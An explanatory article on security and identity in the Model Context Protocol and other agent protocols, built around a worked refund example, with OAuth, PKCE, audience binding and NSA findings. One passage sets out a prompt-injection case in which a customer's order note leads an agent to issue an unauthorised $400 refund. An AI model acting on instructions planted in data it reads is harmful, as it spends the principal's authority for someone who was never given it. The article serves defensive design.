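# Security and identity in the protocols AI agents use to call tools

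## How an AI agent calls a tool and whose authority it uses

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal that a person has set. The model only produces text, so the agent has to ask another program to look up an order or move money. A tool is an operation that such a program offers. A tool-execution protocol is a shared message format that an agent uses to find out what tools exist and to ask another program to run one.

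The most widely used of these is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024. A developer who writes one MCP server can offer it to every AI application that supports the protocol. The maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software libraries in their July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Some of those downloads come from automated builds, so the figure better indicates how much software relies on MCP than how many people use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, reports over 950 servers in the directory for the company's Claude assistant, with millions of daily users.

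Some of those servers can spend money or delete records, and when one receives a request to do so, it must determine whose authority the request relies on. For example, a customer returns a lamp to the shop where Maya works, and Maya asks the shop's AI assistant to refund $40 on order 1182.

### One refund, from request to reply

In MCP, the assistant is the host, the AI application that Maya sees. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a host with one client for each server. A client is a connector inside the host, and a server is the program that offers the tools. The shop's assistant might have one client for a payments server and another for an order-records server. The host keeps the whole conversation, controls which connections exist and handles Maya's consent. By design, the payments server receives only the information about Maya that comes with a request, and it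 cannot read the rest of the chat or look into the order server.

Before the model can choose a tool, the host needs a list of the available tools. The payments client requests it by sending the server a `tools/list` message. Each entry in the server's reply has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs. One entry might be `create_refund`, which takes an order number and an amount. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into a single registry for the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes.

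Merging can cause name conflicts because a tool's name is unique only within its own server. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns that two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. It also warns against using the servers' self-reported names to tell them apart, since two servers can use the same name. The host should add its own label to each tool.

Next the model reads Maya's sentence together with the registry and writes a tool name and some arguments. It picks `create_refund` by matching her request to the tool's description, without a programmer having linked the word "refund" to that tool. The maintainers recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call and that the host show the inputs before sending them, but the protocol does not prescribe how people must interact with tools.

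The client then sends the call. For the refund it might look like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "1182", "amount_usd": 40 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "shop-assistant", "version": "1.0"
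      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

Maya's name appears nowhere in the message. The `clientInfo` field holds the application's name and version, but the sender fills it in and nobody checks it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), the specification's page on the base protocol, advises developers not to rely on the field for security decisions. Any proof of identity travels outside the message. On a web connection, it is usually in a header of the HTTP request that carries the message.

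The client must send its credential with every request, because the July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions. A server must treat each request on its own and may not infer who the client is from an earlier request on the same connection.

If the call succeeds, the payments server makes the refund and returns a short text result. The host passes the result to the model, which reports the refund to Maya. If the amount is larger than the original payment, the server returns an error that the model can use to correct the call. The server can also request more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then sends the call again with that input attached.

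### A server on Maya's computer or on the web

The messages are the same wherever the server runs. The host starts a local server as a program on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (the "stdio" transport). The desktop version of Claude starts a server for local files this way. A remote server runs on the provider's machines, and clients reach it over HTTP. Sentry, a software error-tracking service, runs a remote server that many clients can use at once.

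A remote server has to find out more about its caller than a local one does. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) place a local server inside the same trust boundary as the host, while they treat a remote one as a network service with all the access-control needs of an ordinary web application. Under MCP's rules, remote servers should use the protocol's authorization framework, while local ones should take their credentials from the environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Local servers still carry risk because they may have direct access to the user's system, as the maintainers point out in Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*.

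Stripe, a payments company, is an example of how this choice affects identity. In mid-2025 it offered a server that a user ran locally and started with the account's secret key. Calls made with that key identify the shop's account, but not the person in the shop who typed the request. Stripe's current documentation, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, describes a remote server that accepts two kinds of access. OAuth, a standard explained below, is for a client that acts on behalf of a particular Stripe user. An "agent API key" is for an AI application that needs independent and lasting access. Stripe set December 2026 as the month when this server stops accepting full-access secret keys and any restricted keys that lack an "Agent" tag. Stripe can tell from a tagged key that an agent is calling, but not which employee the agent is working for.

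### The principals

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person, an organisation or a program. Maya's refund involves five principals.

| Principal | Part in the refund | What the payments server may need to know |
|---|---|---|
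| Maya | Asks for the refund | Does she still work at the shop, and did she ask for this? |
| Her employer | Owns the account and sets the rules | Has it let staff like Maya refund $40, and do so through an assistant? |
| The running agent | Picks the tool and fills in the amount | Which run made this call, and for what task? |
| The host application | Holds the credentials and sends the call | Is this the application the employer approved, or another one using its name? |
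| The tool's provider | Operates the payments server | Was this credential meant for this provider's server? |

The agent and the host are easy to confuse. The host is a product that the shop installed once, and it may have three agents working for Maya at the same time. If one of them starts issuing refunds in a loop, her employer will want to stop only that agent, which is possible only if the server can tell the agents apart.

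Programs are also hard to hold accountable. An agent can have authority over the shop's money, but it can't repay $40 or lose its job, so somebody has to be able to trace what it did to a person or an organisation. Some tools require answers to more of the five questions than others, and a weather server probably requires none.

### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication is checking who is making a request, and authorization is deciding what the requester may do. Even if the payments server is certain that a request comes from Maya's account, it must refuse the request if she asks for a $400 refund and her employer lets sales staff refund only up to $50. The server also can't apply that limit correctly unless it can tell who is asking.

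In delegation, one principal gives another limited authority to act on its behalf. Here, the employer lets Maya issue small refunds, and Maya lets the agent issue this one. She can't delegate more authority than she has, and it would be sensible to delegate much less, perhaps only enough to refund $40 on one order within the next ten minutes.

Many arrangements that look like delegation are cruder. If Maya pastes her own password or the shop's key into the assistant, the assistant can do everything that credential allows, and the server cannot distinguish between the two of them. If the assistant then issued a refund, her employer would see it under her name and could not tell which of them had made it.

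### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is led into using it by someone who lacks that authority. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given Tymshare's compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file for debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing records were lost.

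No single check had failed. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which one applied to each file. He noted that rejecting every file name in the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there, while rejecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users could then give the compiler write access only to files they already had the right to change.

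The payments server can end up in the compiler's position. Suppose it uses one powerful key belonging to the shop for all the staff. Tom, a trainee with no right to give refunds, asks the assistant for one. The server forwards the request under the shop's key, and the payment system behind it receives a valid key with nothing linking it to Tom. Servers that connect agents to somebody else's service are prone to this because they act as both server and client. As Zhou and colleagues describe, such a server checks the credentials of the agent's client and then acts as a client itself towards a service such as GitHub or Slack. MCP's maintainers require these intermediaries to obtain the user's consent separately for each client, and they forbid any MCP server to accept a token issued for a different server.

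The agent can also be the deputy. Suppose the customer has written in the notes on order 1182 that the shop owes them $400. The agent reads the note while working for Maya, with Maya's authority. If it pays the customer, the customer has used authority that nobody gave them. This case is harder than Hardy's. His compiler received the name of the debugging file in a known place, so a designer could attach the user's authority to that place only. A language model receives Maya's request and the customer's note as one stretch of text, and nothing in the text marks which words come with authority.

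One response is to put a check where the model can't reach it. Stripe marks refunds as an action that can require human confirmation when an agent is working under a user's own login. Maya would open a link, review and approve the refund in Stripe's dashboard, then tell the agent to try again. An unapproved request expires after 24 hours. This check is separate from any approval prompt in the host, and it's useful to have both because Stripe's server handles refunds through a general tool, `stripe_api_write`, which covers many other actions. If the host's prompt showed only the tool's name, Maya would know very little about what she was approving.

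### Hashes, keys, signatures and bearer tokens

Most of the proposals for tying an action to a principal combine the same few parts.

A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from any piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change, such as $40 to $400, gives a completely different one. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data with the same hash, so comparing hashes is a quick way to check whether a record or a tool description has changed.

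Public and private keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone, because working out the private key from the public one is not practical.

A digital signature is a value that the owner of a private key uses the key to calculate from a message (normally from its hash). Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact message. If the shop's assistant signed the refund call, the payments server could detect a change to the amount on the way. But the signature shows only which key was used, so the server still needs someone it trusts to vouch that the key belongs to the shop's assistant, or to Maya. An identity binding is such a checkable link between an action or credential and the principal behind it.

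A bearer token is a string that anyone who has it can use. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) doesn't require them to prove that they hold a cryptographic key. Bearer tokens are easy to program with, and Stripe's agent keys are sent this way. But if someone steals a token, their requests look the same to the server as the rightful holder's. Sender-constrained tokens are meant to prevent this by working only with proof that the presenter holds a particular key.

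### OAuth's four roles

OAuth is the web standard that lets a user give one program access to another service without handing over a password. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) defines four roles. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a later draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), illustrates them with a person who wants a printing service to print photos stored on a photo-sharing site. The person is the resource owner, the printing service is the client, and the photo-sharing site is the resource server. The authorization server checks the owner's login and issues the printing service an access token, so the printing service never sees the password.

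In the refund example, the assistant is the client and the payments server is the resource server. "Client" applies in two senses here, because the MCP client inside the host is also the OAuth client. The authorization server may belong to the payments company or to a separate login provider. MCP bases its authorization flow on OAuth 2.1, a consolidated version of the OAuth standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) was still a draft in September 2026.

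IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2023) defines the resource owner as any entity capable of granting access, which need not be a person. Maya clicks "allow", but the money is her employer's, so it is unclear which of them is the resource owner. The client role is also ambiguous, because it covers both the host application and whichever of its agents is running. Even a genuine token, issued for the payments server after Maya consented, may not show which agent sent the call or whether her employer ever agreed to let an assistant give refunds.

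## What the Model Context Protocol specification requires

The MCP specification describes how clients and servers should behave. It shows what protection compliant software would offer, but gives little evidence of how much software complies. The maintainers use a word in capitals to show how binding each instruction is, as is usual in internet standards. MUST is an absolute requirement, SHOULD allows exceptions for a good reason, and MAY leaves the choice to the developer.

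The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* makes authorization OPTIONAL. A remote payments server that accepted refund requests without any credential would still comply with MCP. A web-based server that supports authorization SHOULD use the flow below, but MCP also lets a client and server agree on their own scheme. Every MUST in the flow therefore applies only where a developer has chosen to implement the flow.

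Local servers SHOULD NOT use the authorization flow and instead take their credentials from the environment. For example, if the shop started its payments server on Maya's computer with a secret key, she would not see a consent page.

### Five releases in twenty months

The first release, in November 2024, had no authorization, so anyone who wanted to restrict a remote server had to devise their own method. The March 2025 release adopted OAuth 2.1 but put the login pages on the tool server's own domain. Under the March text (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a client of the server at `https://api.example.com/v1/mcp` looks for details of the login service at the root of `api.example.com`. If it finds none, it uses default addresses there, such as `/authorize` and `/token`. A developer who only wanted to offer a refund tool therefore had to provide a login service on the same domain.

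The June 2025 release separated these jobs. Parecki (2025), who co-wrote the OAuth 2.1 draft, explained at the time that MCP servers no longer issue tokens or handle logins, and that a dedicated authorization server does both. In OAuth's terms, an MCP server became a resource server, which only has to check tokens. The June text from Model Context Protocol (2025) also introduced audience binding, which marks a token as valid for one named server and requires other servers to refuse it.

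The November 2025 release changed how clients identify themselves. In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers an application on a service's website and receives an identifier for it, which works well when there is one central service (Parecki, 2025). But an MCP client often connects to a server whose operator has never heard of it. A client can now use a web address as its identifier and publish a description of itself there. The release also lets servers request wider permissions as the need arises (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

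Anthropic counts the July 2026 release as the fifth. Clients must now check which authorization server a login response came from, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* forbids them to reuse one authorization server's client credentials with another. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls the release "a decisive security-hardening pass". Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, is more reserved, noting that OAuth deployments have used all of these ideas for years and that MCP's core pieces were already in place. Both descriptions are fair, since most of the hardening applies known OAuth precautions to MCP.

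The July 2026 version is still current. A roadmap updated on 16 November 2026 moved the target for the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### Finding the right authorization server

Suppose the shop has just added the payments server to its assistant, and Maya asks to see the payment for order 1182 before she decides on the refund. The assistant has no token for this server. Its client sends the request anyway, and the server refuses it with HTTP status 401, which means that the caller needs a valid credential. The refusal might look like this:

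```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.payments.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="payments:read"
```

A scope is a named permission, and each server chooses its own names. Here `payments:read` would let the assistant look at payments but not change them. When a server refuses a request for lack of permission, it SHOULD name the required scope so that the client doesn't request more access than it needs.

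The web address in the refusal leads to the payments server's protected resource metadata, a short file that lists the authorization servers whose tokens the payments server accepts. If the refusal lacks the address, the client tries standard locations on the payments server's domain. In this example the file lists one authorization server, `https://login.example`. The client then fetches a second file from that address. This file gives the addresses for logging in and obtaining tokens, and lists the features the authorization server supports.

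With these two lookups, the client does not have to guess where Maya should log in. They also make it harder for someone to direct the client to a fake login page, because the address comes from the payments server and not from a web page or a chat message.

The second file also contains the authorization server's issuer, a web address that serves as its name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) requires this issuer to be identical to the one the client used to find the file. The client must discard a file from `attacker.example` that gives its issuer as `honest.example`. Otherwise a malicious authorization server could use another server's name, and the issuer check later in the flow would compare against a false value.

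The search starts from the payments server's address, and MCP doesn't check that this address is correct. If Maya's employer entered an impostor's address, the impostor could list its own authorization server, and both lookups would succeed.

### Identifying the application

Next, the client must give the authorization server an identifier. With the method from November 2025, the identifier is a web address, such as `https://assistant.example/client.json`, for a file that contains the application's name and redirect addresses. A redirect address is where the authorization server sends the browser after the user logs in.

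Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the identifier in the assistant's metadata file matches the one in the login request, and that the request uses a redirect address listed in the file. These checks stop someone from starting a login in the assistant's name and having the result sent to their own website.

The protection is weaker for a desktop application, whose redirect address is usually on `localhost`, the user's own computer. Another program on that computer could use the same kind of address and pose as the assistant. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that the published file cannot prevent this by itself. Authorization servers must clearly display the hostname of the redirect address, and they should show an extra warning if an application has only `localhost` addresses.

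A client MAY also prove its identity with a private key, and the authorization server can look up the matching public key. Without that proof, the identifier is closer to an unverified claim. Dissanayaka describes the client as identified without prior enrolment, but not authenticated as a specific agent instance.

### PKCE and the stolen code

After Maya logs in, the authorization server sends a short-lived authorization code through her browser instead of the token itself. The client then exchanges the code for a token over a direct connection. Other software can sometimes observe redirects as browsers and operating systems pass them along, so a thief might obtain the code.

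PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) makes a stolen code useless on its own. Before opening the browser, the client generates a long random value called the verifier. It sends only a hash of the verifier, called the challenge, with the login request:

`challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier))`

SHA-256 is the hash function, and BASE64URL encodes the result in characters that are safe in a web address. When the client exchanges the code, it sends the verifier itself. The authorization server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge it received earlier. An attacker who has seen both the code and the challenge can't work out the verifier, so the attacker's attempt to exchange the code fails.

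PKCE matters most for applications like a desktop assistant. The same program runs on thousands of computers, so a password built into it would not stay secret for long. PKCE instead uses a new secret for each login.

The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol specification already required clients to use PKCE. The November 2025 version added that a client must first confirm that the authorization server supports PKCE, and must stop if the server's metadata doesn't list it. Without this check, a client couldn't tell if the server had ignored the PKCE challenge, because the login would complete as usual.

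### Naming the server that the token is for

The login request also has a `resource` parameter with the address of the payments server. Put together, and without the encoding that a real web address needs, the request might look like this:

```text
https://login.example/authorize
  ?response_type=code
  &client_id=https://assistant.example/client.json
  &redirect_uri=http://localhost:3000/callback
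  &scope=payments:read
  &resource=https://mcp.payments.example
  &code_challenge=(hash of the verifier)
  &code_challenge_method=S256
  &state=(random value)
```

The authorization server should then issue a token whose audience is `https://mcp.payments.example`. Suppose the shop also uses a server for staff rotas, and both servers accept tokens from `login.example`. The assistant sends the rota server a token whenever Maya looks up her shifts. A dishonest operator of the rota server, or an intruder who had taken it over, might be able to use that token to access the payments server. Audience binding identifies the rota server as the token's audience, so the payments server must refuse it.

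The client must send the `resource` parameter in every login, whether or not the authorization server supports it. MCP servers must check that a token was issued for them. The specification does not require authorization servers to support the parameter, and it describes the benefit as available only when they do.

If `login.example` ignored the parameter, its tokens might not name any server. A payments server that checked for its name would then have to refuse them, unless it could verify in some other way that it was the intended recipient. Without any such check, the server might accept them and lose the protection. Audience binding therefore depends on the choice of authorization server, which a tool developer at a large company may not be able to influence.

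### Maya's consent and the issuer check

The client opens the login page in Maya's browser. She logs in, sees a page that names the assistant and the permission it requests, and approves. The name comes from the file that the application's developer published. Anyone can publish a file with the name "Shop Assistant" in it, so the hostname on the page is better evidence of who is requesting access.

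The browser then returns to the client with the authorization code and the `state` value from the request. The client SHOULD discard a response whose `state` doesn't match, so that it doesn't accept the result of a login it never started.

The July 2026 release added another check against mix-up attacks at this point. In a mix-up attack, someone who runs one authorization server makes a client attribute a login response to the wrong authorization server. Suppose the assistant also uses a weather server, and an attacker runs the weather server's authorization server. If the assistant mistook Maya's payments login for a weather login, it would send the payments code to the attacker. PKCE would not help, because the client would send the verifier along with the code.

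This mistake is hard to make in an ordinary application with a single login button, but an MCP client may be registered with a dozen authorization servers at once. *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a post from the network-security company Tigera, treats the risk as especially relevant to MCP for this reason.

The defence is a parameter called `iss`, in which the authorization server states its issuer. The client records the issuer that it expects before it opens the browser. When the response arrives, it compares the two values character by character, and even an extra slash at the end counts as a mismatch. What it does next depends on the response:

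- If `iss` is present, the client must compare it and reject any mismatch.
- If `iss` is absent but the authorization server's metadata promised it, the client must reject the response.
- If `iss` is absent and the metadata made no such promise, the client proceeds.

In the last case, this check doesn't protect the client. Lauber (2026) explains the compromise in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses*, the proposal behind the change. Many authorization servers don't yet send `iss`, so a client that required it couldn't connect to them. Lauber also considered the other standard defence, a different redirect address for each authorization server, but a client's published file is static and can't list an address for every server the client might meet. The maintainers expect to require `iss` from authorization servers in a later revision.

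### The token exchange and the call

The client now sends the code, the verifier and the `resource` parameter to `login.example`, which returns an access token. `login.example` may also return a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the client can use to get new access tokens without sending Maya back to the login page.

The client then repeats its original request with the token in a header. It must never put the token in a web address, where logs and browser histories might keep a copy. The payments server checks that the token is valid, unexpired and meant for this server, and only then looks up the payment for order 1182.

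Even after a secure login, anyone who copies Maya's bearer token from the assistant's storage or a server's logs can use it until it expires. Audience binding limits the stolen token to one server. Authorization servers SHOULD also issue short-lived access tokens, though the specification sets no maximum lifetime.

The payments server may need another company's service, such as a card processor, to complete a refund. It must not pass Maya's token to that processor and must instead use a separate credential issued by the processor's authorization server. The June 2025 specification bans token passthrough because the processor might trust the token as though it belonged to the payments server, or might assume that someone earlier in the chain had already checked it.

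The ban also makes accountability harder. It stops Maya's authority from spreading to companies she never dealt with, but it also means the card processor receives the payments server's credential instead of hers. The processor can later find out who asked for the refund only if the payments server kept a record, which the MCP flow doesn't require.

### Asking for permission to refund

Maya sees that the customer paid $40 and asks the assistant to refund it. The token covers only `payments:read`, so the server SHOULD refuse with status 403 and the error `insufficient_scope`, and name the scope a refund needs, perhaps `refunds:write`. The client then starts a step-up authorization, which runs the login flow again with a longer list of scopes. The authorization server can ask Maya for approval, and the client retries the refund with the new token.

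When a client requests a new scope, or permission, it has to request the old ones too. *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by WunderGraph, a company that builds software for connecting APIs, describes a client library that did not. An agent with a token for reading employee records tried to update one. The library requested write access but dropped read access, so the next read failed. When it requested read access again, it dropped write access, and the browser kept opening for a new login in an endless loop.

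The November 2025 text let servers decide whether to repeat the earlier scopes in a refusal. Since July 2026, clients have been responsible for combining the earlier scopes with those in the refusal, and they should also limit how often they retry.

Combining scopes prevents the loop but weakens the principle of requesting as little access as possible. After the refund, the assistant still holds a token that lets it read payments and issue refunds, and nothing in the flow narrows that access. Maya wanted one $40 refund, but `refunds:write` might cover any order and any amount. A server may determine which scopes a request needs from its details, so the payments server could define a separate scope for refunds above $50. MCP doesn't require such fine-grained scopes. If the server has only one refund scope, it has to enforce the employer's limit with its own rules.

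Step-up also handles only one of the reasons a server might stop a call. Even if the token already covers refunds, the server may need to confirm that Maya is still at the keyboard before it pays out a large sum. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that MCP has no standard way to request this confirmation, and that a developer who used the scope mechanism for it would give the assistant more permission without confirming who was there.

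### Which rules are binding

The table below sorts the main rules by who has to follow them. It applies only to software that uses the standard flow.

| Party | MUST | SHOULD | MAY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Send `resource`; use PKCE, and stop if the authorization server lacks it; check `iss` when present | Request only the scopes it needs; check `state`; try step-up when acting for a user | Prove its identity with a private key |
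| MCP server | Publish its metadata; refuse tokens meant for other servers; never pass a client's token on | Name the scopes that a request needs | Agree with a client on a different scheme |
| Authorization server | Accept only exact matches for redirect addresses; use HTTPS; replace refresh tokens regularly for applications that can't keep a secret | Send `iss`; issue short-lived access tokens; support web addresses as client identifiers | Accept only clients from domains it trusts |

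Most of the firm requirements apply to clients and MCP servers, while several important provisions for authorization servers are only recommendations. An authorization server could always omit `iss` and issue access tokens that last for months while still satisfying every MUST in its row. The maintainers' position is understandable, since many of these servers belong to companies that built them for other purposes long before MCP existed.

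### What a valid token leaves open

When the refund request arrives with its new token, the payments server can reasonably conclude that someone with Maya's login approved access for an application with a particular identifier. It can also conclude that an authorization server it trusts issued the token for use at the payments server. It may not be able to read Maya's name from the token, because MCP does not prescribe the token's contents beyond what is needed to establish the audience.

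None of this identifies the running agent. All of Maya's agents can use the same token, with the same user, client identifier and audience, so the payments server cannot tell from the token which agent is misbehaving.

The client's description of itself doesn't fill this gap. The July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) states that each request carries the "client identity", but this phrase refers to the `clientInfo` field, which is unverified and optional. The specification has no rule that links this field to the client identifier from the login, so a request could have a token that Maya approved for one application and the name of a different application in `clientInfo`. The maintainers intend both `clientInfo` and `serverInfo`, the field in which servers describe themselves, for display, logging and debugging.

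The language model isn't part of the flow either. The host could switch models halfway through a conversation, and the token would still work. Her employer may have approved the assistant based on tests with one model, but the payments server can't tell from the token whether that model chose the refund.

The hardest thing to establish about a call is which instruction prompted it. Suppose Maya has approved `refunds:write`, and the assistant then acts on the customer's note on order 1182 and requests a $400 refund. The token is genuine, the audience is correct and the scope is sufficient, so the request passes every check in the flow. Only a rule about amounts or a separate confirmation would stop it. Dissanayaka traces the problem to the timing of consent, because OAuth captures it once and an agent may act on it hundreds of calls later in ways the user never imagined.

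Some agents also work without a user present, such as overnight on a company's servers. OAuth lets a program obtain a token on its own behalf, but the maintainers acknowledge in their November 2026 roadmap that MCP authorization "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". They report that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens to get around this. A working group on agent identity is forming, and its planned work includes sender-constrained tokens and a standard way for agents to reach servers under their own identity or one delegated by a user. The maintainers describe these plans as current thinking and do not firmly commit to including them in the March 2027 release.

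## What security reviews found missing in the protocols

A security review of a protocol usually starts with a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and who could cause it. The reviewers list the assets worth protecting and the parties that handle them, then mark the trust boundaries, where data or requests pass from one party's control to another's. At each boundary, they ask what a dishonest, compromised or careless party could do.

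For Maya's refund, the assets include the shop's money, the customers' records and Maya's access token. One trust boundary lies between the assistant and the payments server, and another between the order notes, where a customer can write anything, and the model that reads them. At the first boundary, a reviewer would ask what happens if a stranger sends `create_refund`. Because authorization is optional, a server could comply with the protocol and still pay the stranger. The reviewer can report this as a missing guarantee even if no one has stolen a refund.

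A threat model can't show how often a missing protection leads to harm. A payments company may require a login even though MCP doesn't, and attackers may ignore many of the servers that don't require one.

### The NSA's findings

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published an information sheet, *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Security Design Considerations for AI-Driven Automation*, in May 2026, two months before the latest MCP release. It is written for organisations that use MCP for sensitive work. It covers weaknesses in the protocol and mistakes developers make when using it, and lists several real-world incidents.

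In May, MCP still had sessions, which let a server treat a series of requests as one conversation, but the protocol did not define how to link a session to an identity. The NSA found that many implementations had no authentication, and that others often failed to separate permission to read a record from permission to delete it. It gave no figures for either problem.

The NSA also criticised MCP for relying on bearer tokens without mandatory rules on refreshing, revoking or reusing them. This criticism is slightly too broad, because MCP has a rule on replacing refresh tokens, but it holds for access tokens. If the shop dismisses Maya at noon, no MCP rule requires anyone to cancel the token she approved that morning.

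Approval of later changes was weak too. Maya's employer might approve a payments server that can only look up payments. If the provider later adds a refund tool, the assistant can often start using it without anyone reviewing the change. The NSA also found that many implementations recorded little or nothing because MCP has only basic guidance on logging. Such sparse records would make a disputed refund hard to investigate.

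### Signing a message and binding it to a time

MCP relies on TLS, the encryption that secures web connections, to protect messages in transit, but TLS protects a message only within a single connection. Suppose the shop sends its calls through a gateway, a service that checks and records them. If the gateway decrypts each message and forwards it over a new connection to the payments server, the server can't detect whether the gateway changed $40 to $400.

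The NSA recommends putting a signature inside the message itself, along with an expiry time and data that would expose a repeat. It does not prescribe a format, but the assistant might sign something like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "create_refund",
  "arguments": { "order": "1182", "amount_usd": 40 },
  "server": "https://mcp.payments.example",
  "expires": "2026-12-05T10:02:00Z",
  "nonce": "(random value)"
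}
```

A nonce is a value that the sender uses only once. The payments server would reject a copy of the message sent an hour later because it had expired, and a copy sent within seconds because its nonce had already been used. A different server would reject the copy because it was meant for the payments server.

Signing would not stop every duplicate refund. Under the July 2026 rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) changelog, a broken connection loses the request in progress, and the client has to send it again as a new request with a new ID. By then the payments server may already have paid. The second request is genuine and freshly signed, so it would pass all the checks, and the customer would receive $80 in total. The NSA notes that MCP does not enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect. To make refunds idempotent, the payments server needs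 an identifier for the refund itself that stays the same when the client retries.

### What the July 2026 release changed

The July release altered some of what the NSA had criticised, but it did not make authorization mandatory.

| NSA finding | Change in July 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| No required link between a session and an identity | MCP has no sessions, and servers must treat each request on its own | A duty to identify the person or agent behind a request |
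| Optional authorization | None | A required credential, even for tools that move money |
| No full set of rules for a token's life | Clients must keep separate credentials for each authorization server | A maximum lifetime and a duty to revoke |
| Changes without fresh approval | Clients can ask for notices of tool changes through a new message stream | A duty to ask the user or employer again |
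| Thin logs | MCP documents a standard place for trace identifiers, which help people match log entries across systems | A duty to keep an audit log |

Servers should also now list their tools in a consistent order. The maintainers added this rule to help with caching, but it also makes it easier for a host to detect changes by hashing the list.

Akamai, a network security company, concluded that the release, which removed sessions, ended session hijacking at the protocol level, as well as unsolicited prompts from servers. But it warned that each application now has to manage its own state, which creates new openings for abuse. For example, if a large refund takes three calls, the payments server can issue a handle, an identifier such as `refund-7731`, which the model passes back with each call. If the server doesn't check that the handle belongs to the caller, anyone who obtains it might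 be able to continue Maya's refund, as they once could with a stolen session identifier.

### How four agent protocols handle identity

MCP connects agents to tools. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three protocols that connect agents to one another: Agent2Agent (A2A), Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP).

Google introduced A2A in April 2025 for agents that hand tasks to other agents. Each agent publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do, and agents authenticate with OAuth 2.0 and signed tokens. But each agent writes its own card and no global rule requires unique names, so the shop's assistant could find two agents called "Card Processor". The researchers treat the cards as unsigned, although version 0.3 of the A2A specification, from July 2025, added an optional field for signatures.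 A signed card would let the assistant detect tampering if it already knew which key to trust. Because signing is optional, the card's integrity still depends on how each organisation deploys A2A, as the researchers argue.

Agents using Agora exchange protocol documents to agree on how to communicate. Agents name themselves, and proof of identity is optional. An agent can refer to a document by its hash, which shows that the text is unchanged but not who wrote it.

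ANP has the strongest identity checks of the four. It uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. Each DID leads to a public key, and its owner proves control of the DID by signing with the matching private key. No central registry has to issue DIDs, and two agents can't share one. But a DID doesn't show that its owner is a real card processor. ANP agents declare their own abilities, and Anbiaee and colleagues warn that a malicious agent could make false claims to attract work.

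### Twelve risks and how the researchers rated them

Anbiaee and colleagues adapted a risk-assessment guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They identified twelve weaknesses across three stages of a protocol's use:

- **Creation:** weak identity checks, registration files that anyone could alter, names that others can copy, and no baseline security policy.
- **Operation:** components with no verified link to their provider, loose control over shared data, more privilege than a task needs, and no limits on the number of requests.
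- **Update:** old credentials that stay valid, a return to vulnerable versions, unverified updates, and uncontrolled changes in the software that a component depends on.

For each weakness in each protocol, they rated likelihood and impact as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), and multiplied the two:

`risk = likelihood × impact`

A score of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. For example, a weakness with medium likelihood and high impact scores 6.

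The researchers rated "likelihood" by whether each protocol makes a control mandatory, makes it optional or lacks it, and by how exposed a typical deployment would be. They did not use incident data because the protocols had few public deployments. A high rating therefore means that an attack would be easy, but it is weak evidence of how often anyone tries one.

| Stage | MCP | A2A | Agora | ANP |
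|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | Above A2A | Middle of the range | Above A2A | Low to medium |
| Operation | High | Medium | High | Mixed |
| Update | High | Medium to high | High | Lower than the others |

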